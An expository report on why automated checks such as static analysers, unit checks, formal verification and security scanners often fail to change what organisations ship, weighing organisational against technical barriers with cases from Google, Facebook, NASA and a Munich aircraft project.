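# Organisational barriers to putting automated checks into engineering and release workflows

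## What has to happen for an automated check to change what an organisation ships?

An automated check is a program that tests an artefact against a stated rule and reports each breach. An artefact is anything an engineering team produces and maintains, such as code, a requirement, a design model or a trained AI model. Engineers write these checks because artefacts change daily and nobody can reread all of them after each change. The rule may be as narrow as "no password appears in the source code" or as broad as "this AI model gives no working help to someone planning a cyberattack".

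The output of a check is a list. Nothing that a customer receives changes until somebody edits an artefact or holds back a release because of what is on the list, and that somebody is often not the person who wrote the check. The main terms for the checks, the people and their decisions are these:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check | A program that tests an artefact against a stated rule and reports each breach | A script that looks for passwords in source code |
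| Consistency check | An automated check that compares two artefacts that ought to agree, often the work of different teams | A script that compares a wiring diagram with the parts list |
| Finding | One reported breach of a rule, whether or not it turns out to be a real fault | "Line 212 contains a password" |
| Owner | The person or team with both the duty and the authority to change an artefact | The payments team, for the payments code |
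| Check maintainer | The person or team that keeps the check running, accurate and up to date | A tools engineer who updates the password script when the format of passwords changes |
| Routing | Deciding who receives a finding | Sending the password finding to the payments team and not to the security desk |
| Gate | A check whose failure stops a change or a release until someone acts | A set of tests that must pass before new code can join the main version |
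| Advisory check | A check that reports findings but stops nothing | An automatic comment that suggests a clearer name for a variable |
| Waiver | A recorded decision to go ahead although a gate has failed | A signed note that lets a release out with one failing test, and gives the reason |
| Safety evaluation | A test of an AI model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards, which informs training or release | A trial, before launch, of whether a new model can break into a simulated network |

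"Owner" is the term most easily used too loosely. GitHub's documentation page *About code owners* describes code owners as the people or teams responsible for code, and requires them to have permission to change it, so a team that is responsible for a file but can't edit it is not an owner in this sense.

Consistency checks require more cooperation than most checks because the two artefacts they compare often have different owners. They are also needed, because keeping many models consistent by hand is difficult, as *From Scattered to Structured* (2026), a proposal for automating the upkeep of architectural knowledge, points out.

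### How a change reaches a release

In the usual workflow, an engineer edits a copy of the code and proposes the change. A colleague reviews it, and a server builds the program from its source and runs the tests, a practice called continuous integration. If the reviewer approves and the tests pass, the change goes into the main version, from which the organisation later makes a release.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how one very large company checks changes to its code. Any Google engineer may propose a change to any code, but an owner of that code has to approve it, and owners need a review of their own changes too. The build-and-test system runs on every change and notifies the developer whose change broke something. Much of the validation before release is also automatic.

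A new check can join this route only if the people who design it agree. Google's *Release Engineering* says that the company's specialist release engineers work out the steps with product engineers and the engineers who keep services running. Google's *Continuous Integration* adds that components often belong to developers in other teams or companies, who deploy on their own schedules.

Where a check runs in the workflow determines how easily developers can bypass it. Google shows many findings as code review comments, which developers can ignore. It can also run a check that blocks the change from entering the codebase, or build the rule into the compiler so that offending code does not compile. One of its advisory consistency checks lets developers mark sections of two files that must change together, and warns them when only one section has changed.

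A typical gate is the protected branch, a main version of the code that accepts changes only under certain conditions. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that an administrator can name checks that every change must pass and can require a code owner's approval. However, a check with the status "skipped" does not block a change, and by default the restrictions do not apply to administrators.

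### One unit check, seven steps

In an invented example, Team A maintains a water pump's interface specification, which gives flow in litres per second. Team B writes the control code, and one of its engineers has the code send flow in litres per minute, so the numbers differ by a factor of sixty. A script compares the units in the specification and the code, and it can detect the mismatch.

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 after a ground program wrote thruster data in pound-seconds into a file for which the interface specification required newton-seconds. The navigation software then underestimated the effect of the thruster firings by a factor of 4.45, and the spacecraft arrived at Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). A later NASA summary, *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap*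 (2009), reports that neither the programmers nor the testing team properly used the written specification.

A milder case comes from the Technical University of Munich, where one group defines the interfaces of experimental aircraft, a second builds the flight-control model and a third writes the low-level code. Schlautmann, Sinitsyn and colleagues (2026), in *From Architecture to Binary*, report that some actuators took position commands in steps of 0.1 degree and others only in whole degrees. The modelling group reconciled the differences case by case. The resulting errors typically went unnoticed until system-level testing, when commands were wrong by orders of magnitude.

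Before the pump script can prevent this sort of thing, somebody has to state the rule precisely enough for a program to check. Ordinary code records the number 12 and not "12 litres per second", so an engineer has to add the units as annotations. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) presents a tool that reads units from comments in scientific code, and it found bugs and undocumented conversions in real models. *A Discipline of Programming with Quantities* (2022) deals with errors that conventional unit checkers cannot detect, where two different quantities share a unit, as torque and energy do. Teams A and B also have to accept that the specification is binding, and someone needs the authority to declare it so. In Munich, the interface group did more about units by making a decision than any check did. It adopted the convention that all parameters use SI units, and automatically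 generated code now handles the conversions.

The script must also be able to read both artefacts, but specifications and code are kept in different tools. *Team-oriented Consistency Checking of Heterogeneous Engineering Artifacts* (Tröls, Mashkoor and Egyed, 2021) describes one way to bring them together. An adapter for each tool translates its internal data into a common format and sends the result to a shared store, where a checker applies a predefined set of rules. The versions must also match. The Munich models didn't reference the revision of the interface file behind them, so no tool could detect when a model had gone out of date. None of this engineering helps if team A will not give the script access to its specification. Somebody also has to spend time on an adapter that may mainly benefit another team.

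Running the script is largely a technical matter. The script has to start at the right moment and finish while the answer is still useful. In Munich, incompatible interface versions used to come to light only after a build of 20 to 60 minutes, and the new design compares the versions before the build starts. But team B owns its build system, so a job that adds ten minutes to every change needs the team's consent. A check can also run reliably and have little effect if it isn't part of the normal workflow. In 2006 Google began to run FindBugs, a program that looks for common mistakes in Java code, over its codebase every night, with the results on a dashboard. Sadowski and colleagues write that developers made little use of the dashboard because it was outside their usual work.

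Then the finding has to reach someone. Sending a message is easy, but choosing the recipient is harder because a mismatch between A's document and B's code does not reveal which is wrong. Schlautmann and colleagues address a related problem, announcing interface changes, by sorting the changes into five categories, each with its own recipients. For example, a change to the message-encoding layer goes to the low-level programmers, while a change to a function parameter goes to them and to the modelling group. A program does the sorting, but people had to agree on who needs to know what. The orbiter's navigators lacked that clarity. Within about a week of first using the thruster files, in April 1999, they could see that the data were anomalous, but they relied on e-mail instead of the formal procedure for reporting anomalies. NASA's investigators thought this had contributed to the problem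 being overlooked.

Whoever receives the finding must judge it. It may be harmless, for example if team B converts the units in a later module that the script does not read. Clear messages and a low rate of false alarms are technical matters, but a person who knows both artefacts still has to spend an hour looking. Google's engineers count a finding as an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action on it, even if the fault was real. About once a week, a developer complained that one of their checks was mistaken, though the check was right each time. The team rewrote the message to say plainly what the code accepted, and the complaints stopped.

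The next step is a fix or a waiver. Correcting a factor of sixty may take one line, but team B's owner has to approve it, and if the pump has already been through system testing, somebody has to pay for another round. With a waiver, the project knowingly goes ahead without the fix. NASA's *SWE-126*, a handbook page on departures from its software requirements, defines a waiver as a documented authorisation that releases a project from a requirement already under formal change control. The engineering and safety authorities must both approve it, the responsible manager formally accepts the risk, and the reasons go into the project's records. An administrator who merges past a failed gate on GitHub without writing anything down has not granted a waiver in this sense.

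Finally, the rule has to stay current. If Team A adds a second pump with different units, or moves its specification to a new tool, the script starts producing nonsense or no output. The repair may take an afternoon, but it has to be part of a check maintainer's job, and Team A has to give warning of the move. At Google, reviewers and authors can click "Not useful" on a finding, which files a bug with the team that owns the check. If the ratio of such clicks goes above 10%, the platform team switches the check off until its authors improve it.

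### What one weak step costs

Suppose that 100 unit faults enter the pump code over some years, and that each of the seven steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. (For the upkeep step, success means that the rule was current when the fault arose.) The share that someone deals with is 0.9 multiplied by itself seven times:

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

So only 48 of the 100 faults end in a fix or a deliberate waiver, even though each step works 90% of the time. If the script always ran flawlessly, the number would rise only to 53. If routing worked 30% of the time and the other steps stayed at 90%, it would fall to 16. To deal with 90 of the 100 faults, every step would have to succeed about 98.5% of the time.

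These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the same ten faults fail at every step, for example because they are all in a module that nobody maintains, the organisation deals with the other 90. If each step loses a different ten, it deals with 30. Real cases are probably closer to the first pattern, since a team with no time to judge findings is unlikely to have time to fix them.

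Google has published counts for part of such a chain. In May 2009, hundreds of its engineers spent a week on a backlog of 9,473 warnings that FindBugs had already produced. They reviewed 3,954 of them, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, which is 16% of those reviewed and about 7% of the total. Sadowski and colleagues say that many of the warnings were actual bugs but that a significant fraction were not important enough to fix. A low fix rate (the share of findings that someone resolves) can mean that people neglected good findings or that the check produced unimportant ones, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

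### Technical and organisational barriers

A barrier is technical when the check cannot produce a correct and timely result. For example, a script that checks pump code might misread the notation for litres, or finish after the release has gone out. A barrier is organisational when the result exists but no one can or will act on it. The finding might sit in a mailbox that nobody reads, or go to a team that agrees the code is wrong but has no authority to delay the release. As a rough test, if the fault would still ship even when the right engineer had a correct finding in time, the barrier is organisational.

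Some barriers are both technical and organisational. If team A refuses access to its specification, the script cannot produce a result, which fits the technical definition, but the remedy is to get permission. In Munich, the low-level programmers sometimes corrected the interface file in their own copy, partly because only a member of the interface group could trigger a fresh export from the central database. The next regular export then silently overwrote the corrections, and old faults came back. Automating the export ended the dependence on that group's availability. This has since removed a recurring source of delay, though the evidence is informal and comes from one project in which the full system is not yet in production use.

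The labour of annotating code with units could also reasonably be classed as either a technical or an organisational barrier. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020) reports that unit checking has not spread widely in scientific programming despite the many tools proposed, and suggests this labour as one explanation. In a set of small Fortran programs, software that infers missing units cut the work by about 80%, but somebody still has to find an engineer's time for the rest.

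## Are the obstacles more often organisational than technical?

Research gives mixed support to the common claim that people, ownership and team boundaries cause most of the trouble in introducing an automated check, and that technology is the easy part. Several research groups have listed, counted or ranked the obstacles, though each looked at one kind of check or at something broader than checks. Barriers to digital engineering appear to be mostly organisational, and barriers to security checks mostly technical. For mathematical proofs about software, the answer depends a lot on whom the researchers asked and what they put on the questionnaire.

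### Digital engineering

*Digital Engineering Transformation as a Sociotechnical Challenge* (Xames and Topcu, 2025) offers the best numerical support for the claim. Digital engineering means designing and maintaining a complex system, such as an aircraft, through connected digital models instead of separate documents. It is relevant here because the models have to agree with each other, and consistency checks test whether they do.

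The two researchers searched Google Scholar for publications from 2016 to May 2025 and went through the first ten pages of results for each combination of search terms. They kept about 31 studies, extracted 49 distinct barriers and sorted them into six categories. Their chart shows 11 barriers in culture, 10 in people, 8 each in technology, processes and goals, and 4 in infrastructure. They conclude that failures often stem from social factors, such as workforce readiness and leadership support, and that investing in technology is not enough.

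The paper's table of barriers does not match its chart. The table has 12 barriers under culture and 7 under technology, and two of its row labels seem to be swapped. The row "Goals" contains inadequate IT infrastructure and lack of money, while the row "Infrastructures" contains lack of a clear vision and uncertainty about returns. With the labels switched, the table has 7 barriers for goals and 5 for infrastructure, while the chart has 8 and 4. These discrepancies have little effect on the main result, because technology and infrastructure together account for 12 of the 49 barriers in both versions.

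Some of the sorting is debatable too. The technology category includes lack of data ownership and disputes over intellectual property, and the infrastructure category includes lack of money and lack of time. Moving those four to the organisational side would leave 8 of the 12 technical barriers. Keeping all 12 and adding three that Xames and Topcu count as process barriers (missing standards, poor data quality and processes that don't work together) would make 15. The technical share is therefore between 16% and 31%, and organisational barriers are in the majority either way.

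I would worry more about the unit of counting, if the aim is to say which kind of barrier matters most. <br>

Xames and Topcu count each barrier once, however many of the 31 studies mention it, and the size of a category depends on how finely they divide it. Under culture, they list lack of leadership for change, lack of managerial support and lack of commitment as three separate barriers. Under people, they list fear of job loss, fear of loss of control and fear of using technology separately. Merging each trio would cut the combined total for culture and people from 22 to 18, while all security and privacy problems already count as one barrier under technology. Their chart shows the number of distinct barriers, not how often the studies discuss them, so it doesn't support their claim that cultural barriers are the most commonly discussed.

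The review also covers much more than checks. It deliberately includes digital transformation in other industries, and some of the barriers, such as the difficulty of getting security clearances for staff, have little to do with whether a check becomes part of a release workflow. The review is good evidence that organisations face many kinds of organisational problems when they adopt shared models, but weaker evidence about a consistency check between two models that already exist.

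### Security checks

A review of DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into the workflow of teams that release software often, found the opposite. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (Rajapakse, Zahedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 peer-reviewed papers selected from a search of three databases in June 2020. It identified 21 challenges, of which 9 concern tools, 5 practices, 3 infrastructure and 4 people. It cites 25 papers for the challenges with tools, 20 for practices, 13 for infrastructure and 9 for people, and a paper can count under several themes.

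Many of the tool challenges are about time and accuracy. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, produce many false positives (reported faults that aren't real), and somebody has to review these by hand. A full scan can also take too long to run after every small change. Dynamic analysis tools test a running program, so somebody first has to build, install and configure the software, which is hard to repeat for every release. The practices theme includes work that nobody has fully automated, such as threat modelling, in which people think through how an attacker might proceed.

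The people theme includes developers who feel that the security team judges their work, teams that rarely talk to each other, and managers who do not prioritise security. One developer in the reviewed literature said that "nobody wants to take responsibility for security because it adds nothing".

However, four of the nine tool challenges are security weaknesses in the systems that build and deliver software, such as vulnerable servers, rather than obstacles to using checks. One of the four people challenges, insider misuse of access, is also a security risk rather than an obstacle. Without these five, the review still has more tool challenges (five, from 13 papers) than people challenges (three, from 7 papers), but the gap is smaller.

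In their review, Rajapakse and colleagues write that researchers have studied the people-related challenges least, although these challenges affect the other themes. They call for more work on these challenges and do not conclude that people matter less. The low number of papers therefore partly reflects what researchers chose to study.

Three of the same researchers (Rajapakse, Zahedi and Babar, 2021) also studied practitioners' webinars in *An Empirical Analysis of Practitioners' Perspectives on Security Tool Integration into DevOps*. They started with 426 webinars on one YouTube channel and analysed the 31 about adding security tools to a release workflow. All four of their themes concern tools: outdated technology, limited functions, unreliable output and difficult integration. One speaker contrasted a release process that takes minutes with static scans that run for hours.

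This agreement with the review is weaker evidence than it seems. The study was designed to examine tools, and the speakers were either DevOps experts or representatives of companies that sell products in this market. Someone presenting a new tool has more reason to discuss the faults of existing tools than the boundaries between a customer's teams.

In the same paper, Rajapakse and colleagues cite two earlier studies that ranked the obstacles differently. Rafi and colleagues took challenges from the literature, evaluated them in a survey and concluded that the lack of automated testing tools was the most critical. Witschey and colleagues modelled 14 factors that might influence whether developers adopt security tools, and the strongest predictor was whether developers could see their peers using them. Both results could be right. Developers can't adopt a tool if no suitable one exists, but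 where one does, social factors may explain much of why some developers use it and others don't.

### Formal verification

Formal methods, the most demanding kind of automated check, use mathematics to specify a system and prove things about it, for example that a program meets its specification. In *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) asked 216 professionals in an online survey to rate seven obstacles as no issue, a moderate issue or a tough issue. Respondents rated scalability, meaning usefulness on large and varied systems, as the toughest, followed by skills and education. Those who intended to use formal methods less in future put deficient tools first.

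The questionnaire had no items for money, fit with existing work processes or the reputation of the methods, but respondents added each of these several times. Gleirscher and Marmsoler therefore treat them as at least moderate obstacles, but had no ratings to rank them by. Apart from skills and education, the seven obstacles on the questionnaire were largely technical, so the ranking was almost certain to be mainly technical whatever respondents answered.

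Interviews avoid this problem because people can raise whatever they like. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 practitioners and analysed 29 of the interviews. Deductive verification means proving that code conforms to a formal specification, with software that either constructs the proof or helps a person to build it. The numbers of interviewees who raised the main difficulties were as follows:

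| Difficulty | Interviewees, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| The work needs a lot of expertise | 19 |
| The tools are too slow | 16 |
| Communication with people who are not verification experts is hard | 15 |
| The tools are immature | 13 |
| Proofs need maintenance when the code changes | 12 |
| The costs may outweigh the benefits | 10 |

The researchers derive five main barriers from the interviews: poor value for money, the effort of writing specifications and annotations, the need for expertise, the mixed effects of automation, and the upkeep of proofs. Communication with non-experts is not among the five, although more interviewees raised it than raised upkeep or cost. There can be good reasons for leaving it out, since a difficulty that few people mention may still end a project, but it means the list rests on the researchers' judgement as well as on the counts.

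The sample may also have made technical obstacles more prominent. Of the 30 interviewees, 21 worked in universities or the public sector, and 17 helped to develop a tool that they used, although most of the interviews dealt with industrial projects. People who write proofs know why proofs are hard, but they may seldom be present when a manager decides not to fund them.

The survey and the interviews also differ on upkeep. Survey respondents rated it the least difficult of the seven obstacles, but Brugger and colleagues count it among the main barriers. This is probably partly because the survey covered many kinds of formal method. The interviewees' work is close to theorem proving, and practitioners who use theorem proving were among the most likely to call upkeep a tough issue.

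*Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more positive account, based on interviews with seven practitioners at firms that already use Dezyne, a commercial formal tool for developing and verifying embedded software. They reported little disruption to their existing processes, and they could handle problems of scale by dividing the software into smaller components. Complex algorithms remained difficult to express in a form that the tool could verify. One author works for the company that makes Dezyne.

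### AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks of several steps. Some of them act as automated checks, for example by reviewing code. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about what keeps agents out of regular use. They found four recurring barriers:

- Agents cannot take in all the information they need, partly because it is scattered over many sources.
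- They perform poorly on a company's own programming languages, hardware and internal terms.
- Their output varies, and nobody has a scalable way to establish that it is acceptable.
- Confidentiality rules limit which data can leave the company, which often means using smaller and less capable models.

Four of the companies had experimental agents with capabilities they had not put into regular use. One company under safety regulation had a system that worked through possible malfunctions, assessed the severity of each and produced a table of requirements. Safety-related use required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, and the system could not meet this condition because its answers varied. A human therefore remained responsible for the final evaluation.

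Three of the four barriers appear technical, but the first may be partly organisational. The information is scattered across sources that different people maintain independently, and one participant thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because the agents do not have all the information. Giving an agent access to another department's documents may require an agreement more than a better model. The researchers recruited through professional networks and mostly reached people who already knew about AI, so companies less active in AI may have different problems.

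### Why the counts disagree

These studies measure different things. Xames and Topcu count distinct barriers, Rajapakse and colleagues also count papers, Brugger and colleagues count people, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler ask how tough each obstacle is. These measures can diverge widely. Suppose a company abandons ten checks. Seven were too slow, one had no owner, one needed access that another team refused, and one lost its funding. Three of the four distinct barriers are organisational (75%), but seven of the ten checks were abandoned for a technical reason (70%). The organisational barriers may still be more serious if a faster server would solve the speed problem within a week but the refusal of access would last for years.

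The choice of sources also affects the answer. The security literature probably reports a larger share of tool problems because software researchers can publish a paper on slow scanners once they have built a faster one, whereas they need unusual access to a company to study why two of its departments do not cooperate. Research on digital engineering may have the opposite bias. Xames and Topcu began from a theory of how social and technical factors interact, and only two of its six categories, technology and infrastructure, are mainly technical.

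Some abandoned projects also never appear in any study. If a prototype is too slow, its developers give up before they learn whether another team would have accepted its findings, and any organisational barrier stays hidden. Studies of successful adopters, by contrast, miss the technical barriers that made others give up. A company that could not make Dezyne work on its large systems would probably have stopped using it, and its engineers would not have been among the seven whom Chiari and colleagues interviewed. The survey respondents who planned to use formal methods less, and who blamed the tools, are perhaps the closest evidence available about that missing group.

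### Sorting "too many false alarms"

The result depends on whether each barrier is classed as organisational or technical, even with the same measure and sources. False alarms are a good example because almost everyone complains about them.

False positives can be called a technical obstacle because the analysis cannot tell harmless code from dangerous code, and a better analysis would produce fewer of them. Rajapakse and colleagues accordingly classify them under tools in their review.

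But some false alarms arise because nobody has adapted the tool to the project. The same review passes on advice to leave out code that will never reach customers, switch off web-specific checks for software that is not a web application, and avoid duplicate checks. These changes require a check maintainer with the time to make them and the authority to switch rules off, rather than a better algorithm. False alarms also damage relations between teams. One webinar speaker described growing distrust between security staff, who want most of the findings dealt with, and engineers, who want to release quickly.

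The papers listed in the DevSecOps review make it possible to see what a change of category does to the totals:

| Way of counting | Tool challenges | People challenges | Papers on tools | Papers on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 9 | 4 | 25 | 9 |
| Without the five challenges that are not obstacles to checks | 5 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| False alarms also moved to people | 5 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
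| Disagreement over the choice of tools also moved to people | 5 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The number of tool challenges stays at five in the last two rows because each move reclassifies only part of a challenge. For example, the review treats false alarms and slow scans as one challenge, so moving the false alarms still leaves slow scans in the tool category. By the last row, reclassification has reduced a clear lead for tools to a tie in challenges and a narrow lead in papers, without any new evidence about the companies.

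The same method can favour the technical side. The review classifies developers' lack of security skills as a people problem, while the webinar study, by three of the same researchers in the same year, counts it among the tools' functional limitations. Both classifications are reasonable, since a company can train its developers or buy a tool that needs less training.

Other studies have even looser categories. Zohaib (2023), in *What Practitioners Really Think About Continuous Software Engineering*, asked 93 respondents about challenges taken from 78 papers. Agreement was 92% for culture and 89% for automation. But the automation category as printed, possibly because of a labelling mistake, includes resistance to change and the divide in mentality between developers and operations staff, so comparing the two percentages has little value.

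### Which checks the claim fits

None of these studies followed a set of automated checks from proposal to release and recorded why each one succeeded or failed. Such a study would have to include the prototypes that teams abandoned early, and someone who did not write the checks would need to judge the causes. Without one, the evidence supports different conclusions for different checks.

For security scanners in teams that release often, technical obstacles seem at least as common as organisational ones. The published review attributes more obstacles to tools than to people, and the two are equal only if some obstacles are generously reclassified. Workflow changes can help, such as running a slow scan in parallel with the main release process, but the scan is still slow and somebody still has to sort its false alarms.

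With formal verification, the main obstacles are expertise, scale and cost. Expertise is partly an organisational matter because a company can decide to hire or train people. But the survey and the interviews give little sign that ownership and team boundaries are the main reason most companies do without formal proofs. For AI agents that review engineering work, the main obstacle is establishing that their output is acceptable, though the evidence for this comes from only 16 people in a field that changes quickly.

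The claim that obstacles are more often organisational than technical is most plausible for consistency checks between artefacts that belong to different teams. The digital engineering review supports it only indirectly, as does the Munich group's convention on units. It is harder to judge whether the claim holds for simple and mature checks, because none of these studies treats them separately. Google's little-used FindBugs dashboard suggests organisational obstacles, but it is only one case.

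This evidence better supports the narrower claim that, once a check is fast, accurate and affordable, the remaining obstacles are probably mostly organisational, especially if its findings concern artefacts with different owners. While a check is still slow, noisy or dependent on rare expertise, there is no good reason to assume that ownership and team boundaries are the main problem.

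## Who acts on what a check finds?

A correct finding leads to a fix only if it reaches someone who is allowed to change the artefact, that person understands it, and somebody allows time for the work. When a team writes a test for its own code, all three conditions usually hold without anyone arranging them. In a larger organisation they depend on three roles, and people can easily fill one and overlook the others.

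Besides an owner for the artefact and a maintainer for the check, someone has to release the working time for the fix, usually without a formal title for that role. Suppose a security group maintains a scanner that reports a fault in the payments code, and the payments team has promised a new feature by Friday. The team owns the code, but its manager decides whether anyone spends Thursday on the fault. Naming an owner in a file does not free up time for the fix. Similarly, an organisation that buys a scanner still has to assign someone to repair its bad rules.

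In a talk to programmers, Pugh (2012), the lead developer of FindBugs, argued that engineering effort is "limited and zero sum", so nobody should try to fix everything that is wrong with their code.

### Infer at Facebook

Facebook acquired Infer, a static analysis tool that looks for errors such as memory leaks, when it bought a start-up in 2013. The Infer team first ran the tool once a night over the company's whole Android codebase. They went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers they thought best able to resolve them. The team had worked hard on accuracy and believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false positives, but the developers acted on almost none of the issues they were assigned.

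The team then moved Infer to code review, where it analysed each change a developer submitted and commented on the lines it flagged. After this move, developers fixed over 70% of the reported issues, although the team reported that the analysis and its false positive rate had not changed.

Facebook's developers offered two explanations. The first was that switching context takes effort. A developer working on one problem who receives a report about another has to put the first out of mind and reconstruct the second, whereas during review the code in question is already on the screen. The second was that it is hard to find the right person to deal with an old fault. Whoever introduced it may have left the company, and a developer who knows that part of the code may have moved on to other work. A comment on a new change goes to the change's author, to whom it is probably relevant.

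Only the difficulty of finding the right person concerns ownership, since context switching would discourage an undisputed owner just as much. Code review largely avoids the ownership problem because the system always knows who submitted a change. The submitter is already editing the code, understands it, and has time set aside for the change, whereas an old fault has no such obvious recipient.

To move Infer's reports from a nightly list into code review, Facebook also had to make the analysis faster, as Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues describe in *Moving Fast with Software Verification*. A full analysis of the mobile apps could take over four hours, but comments on a change had to appear within about ten minutes on average. The team therefore ran the full analysis every night and stored a summary of what each function needs and does. During review, Infer reanalysed only the functions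 that the change modified and those that depended on them.

The comparison between the nightly list and code review was not a controlled experiment. The first sample was small, though chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If developers had fixed 2 of 20 issues, and decided on each one independently, an underlying fix rate above about one third would be improbable. (The decisions may not have been independent, for example if several of the issues went to one busy team.)

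A more serious weakness is that the findings differed. In review, Infer normally reports only issues that the change introduces, whereas the nightly list covered existing code. Old code has already been through testing and use, so the faults still in it are more likely to be harmless. A Google survey reported by Sadowski and colleagues supports this. Developers who had seen the same kinds of problem at different stages considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in existing code. They rated 6% of the compile-time issues as critical and none of those in existing code.

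The type of fault also affects how often developers fix what a check reports. Facebook later added an analysis for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Developers fixed roughly 50% of the errors it reported, a lower rate than for Infer's earlier analysis in code review, even though they said they valued the reports because such errors are hard to track down.

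Infer is strong evidence that the timing and placement of a finding matter, but much weaker evidence about ownership. Calcagno and colleagues attribute the poor results of issue lists to context switching "amongst other reasons", without measuring any of them separately. They call getting programmers to react to the reports a "social challenge" and one of the biggest they faced. They responded by starting with a few kinds of error that were known to crash the company's apps, so that developers would come to trust the tool. They also thought it helped tremendously to have a dedicated in-house analysis team, which this report would call a permanent check maintainer.

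### Three attempts with FindBugs

Google tried three ways to get its developers to use FindBugs, and Sadowski and colleagues count all three as failures. The first was the little-used nightly dashboard of 2006. It mixed new findings with old ones, which developers found distracting. It also did not send findings to anyone in particular, so only people who looked for them saw them.

In the second attempt, people handled the routing. Engineers on a small team called BugBot reviewed the new findings and filed bug reports for the most important ones. Penix reports in *Deploying Enterprise-Wide Program Analysis Tools*, a presentation about this work at Google, that in six months the team triaged several thousand warnings and filed over 1,000 bug reports, and that developers fixed over 700 of the bugs.

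That is about 70%, roughly the same as Infer's fix rate in code review, even though the reports came from outside the developers' current work. So a list of old findings can still get bugs fixed. However, the BugBot team chose its reports carefully and developed a ranking based partly on how likely a bug was to be fixed once filed. The fix rate would have been lower if the team had filed everything.

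The main difficulty was the time needed to review warnings. Penix's team had expected to evaluate 1,500 warnings at five minutes each, or 125 hours in total. Instead, there were 5,000 warnings, which took about eight minutes each, or 650 hours in total. In a later year, the team's database collected 497,295 distinct warnings. At eight minutes each, reviewing them all manually would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 33 people working full time for a year. Sadowski and colleagues conclude that manual triage is not sustainable at a large scale.

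Penix also lists reasons why developers don't fix bugs. "Didn't assign the bug to the right person" comes first, followed by out-of-date results, bugs with little impact, false positives and bugs that developers don't understand. This is some of the most direct support for the ownership explanation, because it comes from people who had handled thousands of findings. But he gives no numbers for these reasons, and a second version of the list, next to a newer design of the system, replaces the first reason with "Developers don't know the bug is there". A bug report can fail because it goes to someone who can't act on it or because the person who could act never sees it.

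In the third attempt, FindBugs ran automatically whenever a developer sent a change for review and posted its findings as comments. This was essentially the arrangement that later worked for Infer, but Google dropped it in 2011 when it replaced its review tool, because developers had lost confidence in FindBugs over its effective false positives and because they could each customise the results, so the author and the reviewer of a change might see different findings. The system was also meant to show only new warnings, but it sometimes labelled old ones as new. For this arrangement to work, authors evidently had to trust the check as well as receive its findings at the right moment.

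### Fixit week

In May 2009, Google held a week-long "Fixit" to work on its FindBugs backlog, after the bug reports and before the review comments ended. Because the company set aside time for the work, the Fixit is a useful case for asking what happens once time is available.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the backlog | 9,473 | | 100% |
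| Warnings that engineers reviewed | 3,954 | 42% | 42% |
| Bug reports that they filed | 1,746 | 44% | 18% |
| Bugs that they fixed | 640 | 37% | 7% |

The largest loss is between the backlog and the review, where 5,519 warnings went unreviewed. Pugh's talk suggests a cause other than neglect, because he describes the task as reviewing about 4,000 issues from the bug patterns most relevant to Google. If the organisers chose those patterns beforehand, the engineers reviewed nearly everything they were given, and 16% (640 of the 3,954 reviewed) describes the outcome better than 7% (640 of the whole backlog).

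The last step, from 1,746 reports to 640 fixes, is harder to interpret. The 37% share is correct only if every fix belonged to a report from that week. Pugh gives similar totals, with more than 1,800 bugs filed and more than 600 fixed, but also reports that more than 1,500 issues disappeared from the code within several days. Developers may have corrected some faults without closing a report, or deleted the code that contained them. If all 1,500 were among the reviewed warnings, the share resolved would be about 38% instead of 16%, so a team that measures success by closed reports could miss more than half of the effect.

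Most of the reviewed warnings remained, even by the higher figure. Google had set aside a week for the work, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, although a week may have been too short to write every fix and get an owner to approve it.

### Real faults that were not worth fixing

Another explanation for the low fix rates is that many of the findings were correct but unimportant. In that case, it was sensible for the developers to leave them unfixed, and better ownership would have changed little.

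Pugh's account supports this. He had found thousands of errors at Google, which he calls honest coding mistakes and not matters of style, but they were not causing problems in production. *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software*, an earlier paper by Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, had already divided warnings into false positives, trivial bugs and serious bugs. A trivial bug might be a wrong calculation in a log message that nobody reads. Penix mentions old code, logging code and testing code as typical places for bugs with little impact.

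During the Fixit week, however, engineers said in at least 81% of their reviews that somebody must or should fix the issue. They submitted about 8,000 reviews, and many issues received more than one. If the engineers were right, far more than 640 warnings deserved a fix.

However, reviewers could say "should fix" without having to write the change, test it or risk breaking working code, all of which fell to someone else. The two observations are compatible if a typical FindBugs warning was worth fixing in principle but mattered less than its owner's other work. Low importance probably explains a large share of Google's unfixed warnings, and perhaps of Facebook's first 20 to 30 as well, but neither company published the judgements needed to estimate that share.

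If a fault is trivial for everyone, the check maintainer should remove the rule. If it is trivial for the team that owns the code but causes serious problems for another team, the rule is worth keeping, but the team that has to fix the fault gains little from doing so. The check maintainer can sometimes take on the work of fixing it. Google's Error Prone team, for instance, generated corrections for existing faults and sent them to the code's owners for approval.

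The term "effective false positive" does not make this distinction, because it covers any ignored report, whether the analysis was wrong, the message was unclear or the fault was too small to fix. Penix similarly says that, to a developer, "I don't care" is equivalent to a false positive. The term also covers an ignored report that was correct and serious but went to somebody who could not change the code. A mistaken warning about harmless code is not an effective false positive if it makes a developer notice that the code is hard to read and rewrite it.

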